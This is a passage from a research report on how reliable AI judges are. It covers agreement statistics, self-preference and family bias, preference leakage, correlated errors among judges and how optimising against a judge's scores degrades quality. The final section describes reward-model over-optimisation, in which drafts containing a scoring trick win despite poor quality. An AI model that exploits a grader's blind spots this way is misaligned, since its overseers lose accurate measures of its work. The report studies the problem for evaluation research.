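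An anchor set is a fixed set of works with trusted scores. After the registered tests, Sunkavalli used one to measure each judge's average error and subtracted that error from the judge's scores on other essays. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchor essays, to 162 with 30 and to 160 with 100. It fell to 154 when the correction also adjusted for how widely each judge spread its scores. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, with a typical error of 178.

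Ten essays are enough to get most of the benefit of a simple correction, but a large error remains. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how a judge ranks the essays, so it can't resolve disagreements about particular essays.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite at first failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. A correction based on 100 anchor essays reduced this to 10%, but the judge then passed 16% that should have failed, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong if the single human score counts as right. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make such decisions alone.

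Anchor essays work better for keeping averages comparable across versions. With 100 of them for each version, the false 133-point decline usually shrinks to within 13 points of zero. A team can detect a change without human scores by having the old and new versions score the same essays. Twenty essays would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, 19 points for Opus, takes about 100.

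### Halo

Sunkavalli's registered test suggested that judges show at least as much halo as trained people when they score several aspects of an essay. But it compared judges on the Brazilian essays with people on the English ones. A later comparison on two of the English sets suggested that judges show less halo than people. After allowing for essay quality and severity, a typical judge's scores for different aspects correlated at 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other. The figures for the two people were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

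Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved because the later comparison came only after the first result was known, and a different result might not have prompted it. The same people's halo also looked much smaller when the analysis left out the judges. In a small test, asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo of the cheaper judges.

### When 85% agreement is less than it seems

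Developers often choose a judge by how often its verdicts match human ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way on three public collections of paired answers. In one of these, MT-Bench, experts had picked the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. The judges agreed with the experts 79–85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38–0.51. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8–41.3 percentage points for every judge.

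Chance agreement probably explains only a small part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, because the three verdicts are about equally common. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, but they report about 0.48. The likely reason is that their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, the judges' agreement across all comparisons would be about 65%.

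RewardBench, which has no ties in its human labels, fits this explanation. Its average gap was only 10 points, and chance agreement accounts for about 9 of them. A reported "85% agreement" can therefore be misleading, because some matches are luck and the hardest cases may be missing.

The choice of collection also changes which judge looks best. Llama 3.3 came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Part of the reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that tiny differences decided their ranks, while on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The collections also test different skills, which are picking the answer people prefer on MT-Bench and picking the correct one on JudgeBench.

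Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Of the 17 judges that scored the JudgeBench pairs repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent, with a test-retest score of 0.98 out of 1, but its kappa against the correct answers was 0.29. MiniMax M2.7 was among the least consistent, at 0.88, but had a kappa of 0.72.

Qwen consistently preferred answers in one position. Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest figure of 0.99 but a position bias of 12.5 points.

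### Testing consistency first, then comparing with people

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, from February 2026, separates the two questions and asks them in order. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate a pupil's ability and the difficulty of each question together. Here each piece of work takes the place of a pupil, and each wording of the judge's instructions takes the place of a question. The probability that the judge gives work $j$ a score of at least $k$ under wording $p$ is

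$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the quality of the work as this judge perceives it. The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge is as likely as not to give $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ describes how sharply its scores respond to quality. If a typing error in the instructions makes the judge harsher, the thresholds should move while the quality estimates stay put.

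The first phase needs no human scores. The researchers gave each judge its original instructions and three versions with trivial changes (typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms). To pass, a judge had to meet two conditions. The similarity in estimated quality among works with the same score could vary by no more than 10% across the four wordings, and at least 70% of the variance in the quality estimates had to reflect differences between works rather than uncertainty in the estimates. None of the seven judges passed on every criterion, from the fluency of summaries to the quality of generated images. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to wording.

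Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, also found that trivial changes affect AI judges. None of the four judges they tested was reliable on all four collections. On two collections, layout changes such as extra spaces and blank lines reduced reliability the most, but the tests used only 10 to 16 items per collection.

In the second phase of the item response approach, the researchers compare the judges' quality estimates with estimates from human scores. For summaries, the judges' estimates rose with the human scores. Judges and people differed mainly in how they used the scale, which rescaling might fix. For images, the judges' estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, and the correlation was close to zero. The judges may have been scoring different qualities than people were, which rescaling wouldn't fix.

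Meeting the 70% condition guarantees little. The image judges met it easily, with 80–96%, but hardly agreed with people at all. This can happen because the model estimates quality from the judge's own scores, so it treats any consistent preference of the judge as quality. Strictly, these judges should not have reached the second phase because they all failed the wording test, but the paper reports their results anyway.

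Another of Zhu's objections to the 70% threshold is that the percentage, like KR-20, rises when the works differ more, even if the judge grades no better.

### Three ways classical test theory can mislead

The Spearman–Brown formula belongs to classical test theory, the older branch of measurement theory. Some of the theory's statistics can be computed from one set of verdicts, without knowing the correct verdicts. In September 2026, Zhu examined three of these statistics on the science answers whose correct checklist verdicts were known. One of them, KR-20, was the same for the judge's verdicts as for the correct ones.

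Another is the dependability index, which compares how far the works' true scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do:

$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\text{mean squared distance of true scores from the pass mark } \lambda}{\text{mean squared distance of observed scores from } \lambda}$$

It lies between 0 and 1 and involves a pass mark, so people can easily mistake it for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. But it also drops when many works lie close to the pass mark, however good the judge is.

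Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a harder mismatch to recognise, because it does estimate how often a decision is correct. It treats the checklist's ten lines as a sample from a longer list the examiner could have used, and estimates how often a work's result matches the result it would deserve on the full list. That is useful for an exam with new questions every year, but a developer with a fixed checklist wants to know whether the judge applied those ten lines correctly.

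Zhu's test for all three is to calculate each statistic again on the correct verdicts, as if they came from a judge that never errs. With a pass mark of five lines out of ten:

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Actual share of correct decisions | 0.93 | 1.00 |

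The judge got 7% of its decisions wrong, but a reader who mistook the dependability index for accuracy would think it got 40% wrong. That reader would also think the perfect judge was slightly less accurate than the real one. The 7% excludes 30 answers for which the judge returned no usable verdicts. If those count as errors, accuracy falls from 93% to 80%.

### What a consistency figure can support

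A high test-retest figure is evidence that the same version of a judge, given the same instructions, will produce nearly the same scores again. If the figure stays high when somebody rewords the instructions, the scores don't depend much on their wording, but neither result shows that the scores are accurate.

Low consistency is stronger evidence about a judge's accuracy than high consistency, because it limits how closely the judge's scores can follow true quality, however good its criteria are. But before rejecting the judge, a team should check whether the works were too alike to tell apart.

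Inconsistency can reveal errors without human scores. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. Only one answer in each pair is correct, so at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, and at least 18% of all its verdicts were wrong. The pairs on which it kept its verdict may contain many more errors, but finding them requires correct answers or a grader that doesn't share the judge's mistakes.

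## Do AI judges favour related models and repeat their mistakes?

A team that distrusts its AI judge can get a second opinion, most cheaply from another language model. How useful that opinion is depends on how much the two models differ, since the second may favour the same style of writing as the first or make the same factual errors. The problem is worse when the judge is grading its own work, or the work of a model trained on its output.

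### Do judges prefer their own text?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models compare summaries of news articles, including their own. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recounts the findings that the leading models of the time could recognise their own summaries and favoured them, that models better at recognising their own text showed more bias, and that further training strengthened both effects.

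Familiarity could also explain the bias. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, and it can do the same for text it didn't write. Text that a model can easily predict has low "perplexity" for that model. Its own answers nearly always have low perplexity, because it wrote them by choosing words to which it gave a high probability. A judge that gives higher marks to predictable text would therefore favour its own work even without recognising it, as well as the work of anyone else who writes the same way.

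Both explanations assume that judges are biased, but a strong model may choose its own answer because the answer is better. Early studies counted how often judges chose their own answers, which can't show whether they did so because of merit or bias.

### Subtracting a neutral opinion

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, dealt with this by asking three models from other families to judge the same pairs of answers. They treated the majority verdict as the true one and called it the gold judgment. Their measure of self-preference is

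$$\text{bias} = \text{judge's win rate for its own answers} - \text{gold win rate for the same answers}$$

In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had a gold win rate of 54.5% against Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. As judge, Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, about 2 points too low. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the gold rate would wrongly suggest that Qwen slightly favoured its own answers.

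Other models did overrate themselves. The gap was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges show less self-preference and recommended using them.

The gold judgments also come from language models. On 100 pairs, human annotators agreed with them 74% of the time. The errors mostly cancelled out in the totals, as the gold judges gave the stronger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%. The gold judgments are therefore accurate enough to measure a gap of 40 points but not one of 2.

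The formula can also give a very weak judge a high self-preference score when it has no preference. A judge that picks between two answers at random will choose its own half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, the formula gives it a self-preference of 42 points. This could explain the smallest Qwen model's 41.7 points.

### Comparing with another model's bad answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and a reference model had given a better one, and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a bad answer to the same question from a third model. If the judge is merely confused by the question, it should fall for the third model's answer as often as for its own.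 Only the excess counts as self-preference:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{picks its own bad answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's bad answer})$$

For the Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots, the results were:

| Judge | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over others' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
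| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge was indeed choosing at random. The larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, as Chen and colleagues had found, but a larger share of those mistakes was specific to their own text. The 32B judge chose its own inferior answers about twice as often as other models' inferior answers (22.3% against 10.4%). So the advice to use a larger judge still holds for overall accuracy, but not necessarily for impartiality.

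Even these figures depend on language models to determine which answer was worse. If these gold judges sometimes mark down a good answer, a strong model's supposed failures will include more good answers than a weak model's, and the strong model will be right to prefer them. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem.

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell by 99% on average, and only 2 of 11 judges kept a statistically significant excess. These were the two largest Qwen models, with excesses of 12 and 20 points. Those estimates are rough because the models had answered only 24 and 20 of the problems wrongly.

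On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, 7 of the 11 judges still chose their own wrong answers significantly more often than other models' wrong answers, by 3 to 23 points. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time. On programming tasks, 7 of 11 judges also still favoured their own wrong answers, by 1 to 10 points.

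The MMLU result could simply reflect agreement about the answer. If a judge's own answer is B, it will favour B whoever wrote it, so a third model that wrongly answered C makes a poor comparison. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only third models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. They report consistent results, though with more uncertainty, and suggest that the judges may have been responding to a style of argument.

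They also repeated the news-summary experiment, the best-known experiment on self-preference, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both models chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but they chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. With this control, the judges showed the opposite of self-preference. This reversal is worth having people check, because GPT-5, a later model from the same company, decided which summaries were inferior.

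Averaged over all the tests, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but about half of the tests remained statistically significant. This is possible because the average includes judges with a negative excess, which offset the positive ones. The average reduction therefore doesn't apply to every judge; for Llama 3.3 on MMLU, the reduction was 64%.

The evidence still shows that some judges, mostly larger ones, favour their own text more than its quality or their own confusion can explain. It also shows that early estimates of this bias were much too high. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024. Among newer work, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every tested judge that handles both images and text, though it was relatively low for GPT-4o.

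*RankJudge* (2026), which ranks 21 judges on pairs of conversations generated by a language model, found a related advantage in more recent models. GPT-5.5 ranked 2nd when it generated the conversations and 7th when Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead. The same change moved Claude Opus 4.7 from 11th to 3rd. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generated neither set, came first both times. A model that helps write a test for judges should therefore not be ranked on it.

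Removing self-preference from inside a model is hard. Barzdukas and colleagues edited the internal activity of a Llama judge while it compared summaries, and corrected up to 97% of its unjustified votes for its own summaries. But one type of edit also reversed 87–93% of the votes in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary. That edit seems to have made the judge reject its own summaries regardless of quality.

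### Do judges favour their relatives?

Judges also favour models from their own family, so using a sister model as the judge is not an easy fix for self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers.

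The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more support than the other three judges gave the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Comparing one judge's support for different families is misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment and Yi's the weakest. On that comparison, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points, with 62% support against an average of 46% for the other families, and the Yi judge gave its own family slightly less support than the others.

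The favour was 8.4 points for Google's Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. It remained after Awuni and colleagues controlled for human opinions of the answers. But two annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled, so this control may have missed some differences in quality.

Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of cases, which the analysis counted as ties. A preference for related models can't show up in a tie, so it may be stronger than the averages show.

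This experiment supports the familiarity explanation. A judge gave each successive piece of text a typical probability of about 50% when the answer came from its own family, compared with 25% when it came from another family. After Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each answer was, the measured family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused that part of the bias, because something else that related models share could produce both the predictability and the bias.

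*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* offers weaker evidence of family preference. Four judges built on Qwen models scored one another, and 9 of the 12 scores were higher than expected. Twelve coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

### Preference leakage

A model can acquire a judge's style without belonging to its family. Developers often train a small model, the "student", on answers that a larger model has written, because this is much cheaper than paying people. If they then use the larger model to grade the student, it will be grading an imitation of itself. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem and considered three relations between the model that writes the training answers and the judge:

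- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it from the other or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that no other model's answers would already have shaped them. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the six trained copies against each other on two collections of questions.

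The preference leakage score compares how two judges rate each other's students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the 50% average, or 20% higher. Gemini picks its own student 60% of the time, which is also 20% above the average for that student, so the score is 20%. A score of zero means that the two judges agree on how often each student wins.

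| Judges compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The measure can only detect a preference if the two judges differ on it. If GPT-4o and Llama both favour the same style, and each student model has learned it from its judge, the judges will agree about the students and score zero. The last row therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial.

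The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges and Mistral as the student, the average score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training answers itself. To test whether the effect was inherited, Li and colleagues trained one Mistral model on the judge's answers and a second on the first one's answers. The score for the second model was still 19–22%. When the judge was an older or newer model from the same series as the one that wrote the training answers, the score was 8.9%, and with a more distant member of the family it was 2.8%.

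Leakage also depended on how the student learned. The scores above come from students trained to imitate complete answers. When the larger model only picked the better of two answers and the student learned from these choices, the score fell to 5.2%. Showing a student a few sample answers, without training it, produced no leakage (−2.7%).

Preference leakage is hard to detect. Companies rarely disclose which models wrote their training data, and leakage grows with the share of model-written data, with no safe threshold. Judges also can't identify the models trained on their output. When Li and colleagues tested this, the judges' accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing.

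A small trained text classifier, however, could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The judges were evidently influenced by traits they couldn't identify, as one would expect if familiarity matters more than recognition. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect.

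*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes self-preference, which is a bias of the judge, from leakage, which is a fault in a set-up that uses the same signal for both training and testing. A team can fix the set-up by choosing another judge if it knows the student model's training history.

*CoEval* (2026) simply drops any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. This keeps judges' preference for their own vendor's models out of the score. But the tested model may have learned from another vendor's model, and judges from different vendors may still make the same mistakes.

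### Measuring shared mistakes

Two good students will agree on most exam questions because both know the answers, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of how similar they are. Their wrong answers are more informative. If both wrongly answer "1848" to question 17, they probably used the same bad notes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It used public results from 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions and from 349 models on another set of 12,032. Each question in the first set had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On the second set, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random errors.

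Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that works like kappa:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected from accuracy}}{1 - \text{agreement expected from accuracy}}$$

Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and both wrong on another 25%. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of the latter, or about 8% of all questions, so the expected agreement is 33%. If they actually agree on 60% of the questions, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.4. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost undecided between A and B count as similar even if one chooses A and the other B.

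Both measures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but exam writers try to make some more tempting than others. Some of the agreement will come from a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a better baseline, the rate at which *other* models that get the same question wrong choose the same answer. This shows whether two models are unusually alike, but it leaves out any mistake that all the models share, which also matters when choosing judges.

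### What shared mistakes do to a judge's scores

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller Qwen model scored lower than Llama on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 41% to 51%.

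Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, and it wasn't limited to models from the same family. They call this affinity bias, but it can arise without any preference for similar models, because a judge that has learned a false claim will mark it as correct whichever model makes it.

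Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, all among those 80, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on another 15. The judge gives it 75. A perfect model would get only 80, because the judge would mark its answers wrong on the other 20 questions. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, which makes good and bad models appear closer in ability than they are.

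### Are models becoming more alike?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same. In their dataset with 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a typical increase in only one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points.

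A faulty answer key could produce some of this trend. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so a growing share of their recorded errors will be correct answers that the key marks wrong, and good models would agree on those answers. Goel and colleagues tested another explanation, that hard questions make all models alike, and found only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions.

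Models with different names are sometimes nearly identical. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no published connection between the two models.

Several studies from 2026 confirm that models' errors are correlated, but the evidence that the correlation rises with ability comes mainly from models released before mid-2025. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases counted for less, and errors were not clearly more similar among models from the same family. Removing the 5.5% of questions flagged in an audit of the answer key changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the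 key were not the main cause.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. This comparison is weaker than it looks. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, two people who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors depend only on the outcomes. A fair comparison would need human figures from the same questions.

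### How many graders is a panel worth?

Suppose each of $k$ graders makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two graders' errors correlate at $r$. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

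The average of $n$ independent graders has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

| Graders | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

As the panel grows, $n$ approaches $1/r$. When $r$ is 0.5, five graders are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are still equivalent to fewer than two.

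The Spearman–Brown formula contains the same fraction, but its $r$ is the correlation between the graders' scores, while $r$ here is the correlation between their errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On two similar tasks, they were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent judges.

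Kohli included many ambiguous sentences, on which people also disagree, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority readings. But human annotators' errors on the same items were much less correlated, with an effective number of votes of 5.8. The panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench's paired answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among a different panel of ten judges on RewardBench. At that level, the ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Choosing judges from different families or changing the prompt didn't remove the shared errors.

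### Does a jury of judges give better verdicts?

The formula applies to averages, but juries of judges usually vote, so the gain from voting must be tested separately. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the July 2026 audit of judges, collected several verdicts from the same judge on each pair of answers and took the majority. On one collection, the errors in repeated verdicts correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen 3 judges and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula, five verdicts are equivalent to about 1.0 independent verdicts for Qwen 3 and 1.3 for MiniMax.

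The gains were correspondingly small. The smallest Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. But this example is a poor test because the judge started below 50%. A majority vote among independent voters makes the likelier verdict even more likely, so five voters who are each right 46.3% of the time would reach the right verdict only 43% of the time.

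The audit provides a better test by comparing the juries' actual accuracy with two forecasts, one that assumed independent errors and one that allowed for the measured correlation. On the same collection, the first forecast was typically off by 7.8 percentage points and the second by 0.8. On another collection, they were off by 9.3 and 0.4 points. The second forecast had some advantage because the correlation was measured from the same votes it was used to predict.

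If a judge is right 75% of the time, five independent votes would give the right verdict 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the second method predicts only 76%. The judge gets most questions right every time and most of the others wrong every time, so asking again rarely changes the result.

Juries that mixed different models also did worse in the audit than independent voters would have done. In Kohli's main test, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. On the two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

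A panel can still be useful to a team that doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best one. The nine judges were right only 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel would have gained 4.5 points over a randomly selected member, a modest return on nine times the cost.

When the smallest Qwen judge in the audit debated with much stronger models, their joint verdicts became up to 32 points more accurate between the first round and the last. But the program counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer, and nobody kept the replies. Some of the improvement may have come from judges producing readable verdicts in later rounds.

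Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it appears. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

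## What happens to a judge's scores when a model is trained on them?

AI developers use judges to improve models as well as to measure them. They keep the drafts that a judge scores highest, or they train a model until its answers score higher. Both methods also favor answers that the judge overrates, so a judge that is usually right about ordinary answers can be badly wrong about the answers it helped to produce.

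### Choosing the best of several drafts

The simplest case involves no training. A model writes $n$ drafts, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This example uses the score model from the start of this report, with variances across drafts of 1 for quality, 0.5 for shared bias and 0.5 for noise. All three are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

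On average, each of the three contributes to a draft's score in proportion to its variance, so quality makes up half of any score $s$:

$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{s}{2}$$

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning draft therefore scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality, 0.62 is shared bias and 0.62 is noise.

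If the developer checks the winner with a second judge that has the same bias, the 0.62 from noise disappears on average but the bias remains. The second judge's scores therefore show an average gain of 1.87, about 50% more than the real gain of 1.25. Only a grader without the bias would measure a gain of 1.25 on average.

| Drafts | Score from the selecting judge | Score from a second judge with the same bias | Real gain in quality |
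|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

The second judge's overstatement grows from 0.36 with four drafts to 1.15 with a thousand. But quality rises too, because it always makes up half of the score. A developer who wants good drafts and doesn't care about the exact score has no reason to stop at 16.

### When does more selection make the work worse?

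Quality falls only if the highest-scoring drafts differ from the rest in some way that the normal distribution leaves out. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its quality is −3. With 16 drafts, the trick appears only 1.6% of the time, and the winning draft's average quality is 1.18. With 100 drafts, the average is slightly higher, at 1.32. With 1,000 drafts, the trick appears 63% of the time, and a draft containing it always wins when it does. The average quality then drops to −1.05, worse than that of a draft picked at random.

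A test of the judge on 200 ordinary drafts would have an 82% chance of containing no such trick. The judge would look fine.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a more realistic example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are usually better in the data a grader learned from, the grader may learn that longer is always better. Selecting for high scores then favours answers longer than any the grader has seen, where extra words no longer help. Gao and his colleagues think failures like this caused most of the falls in quality they measured, since independent, normally distributed errors would only have made quality rise more slowly than the score.

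### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how far a developer can push a grader's score before quality suffers. Their graders were reward models, which are language models trained on comparisons between answers to give each answer a single score. Paying people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers to score well with a small model and tracked the scores the large model gave them.

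They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For the best of $n$ drafts, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Sixteen drafts give a $d$ of 1.35 and a thousand give 2.43. The large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

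for selection, and for reinforcement learning, where the score is used to train the model,

$$R_{\text{training}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the grader's errors reduce that improvement. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the first curve peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 drafts.

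The researchers chose the selection formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the peak. Enlarging the writer from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak.

The main limitation is that the experiment defined the large reward model's scores as correct. If that model had learned a bias from the people who trained it, the experiment would have counted the bias as quality. The curves therefore show how the small models diverged from the large one, but a real developer would also have to worry about how far the large model's scores diverge from what people want.

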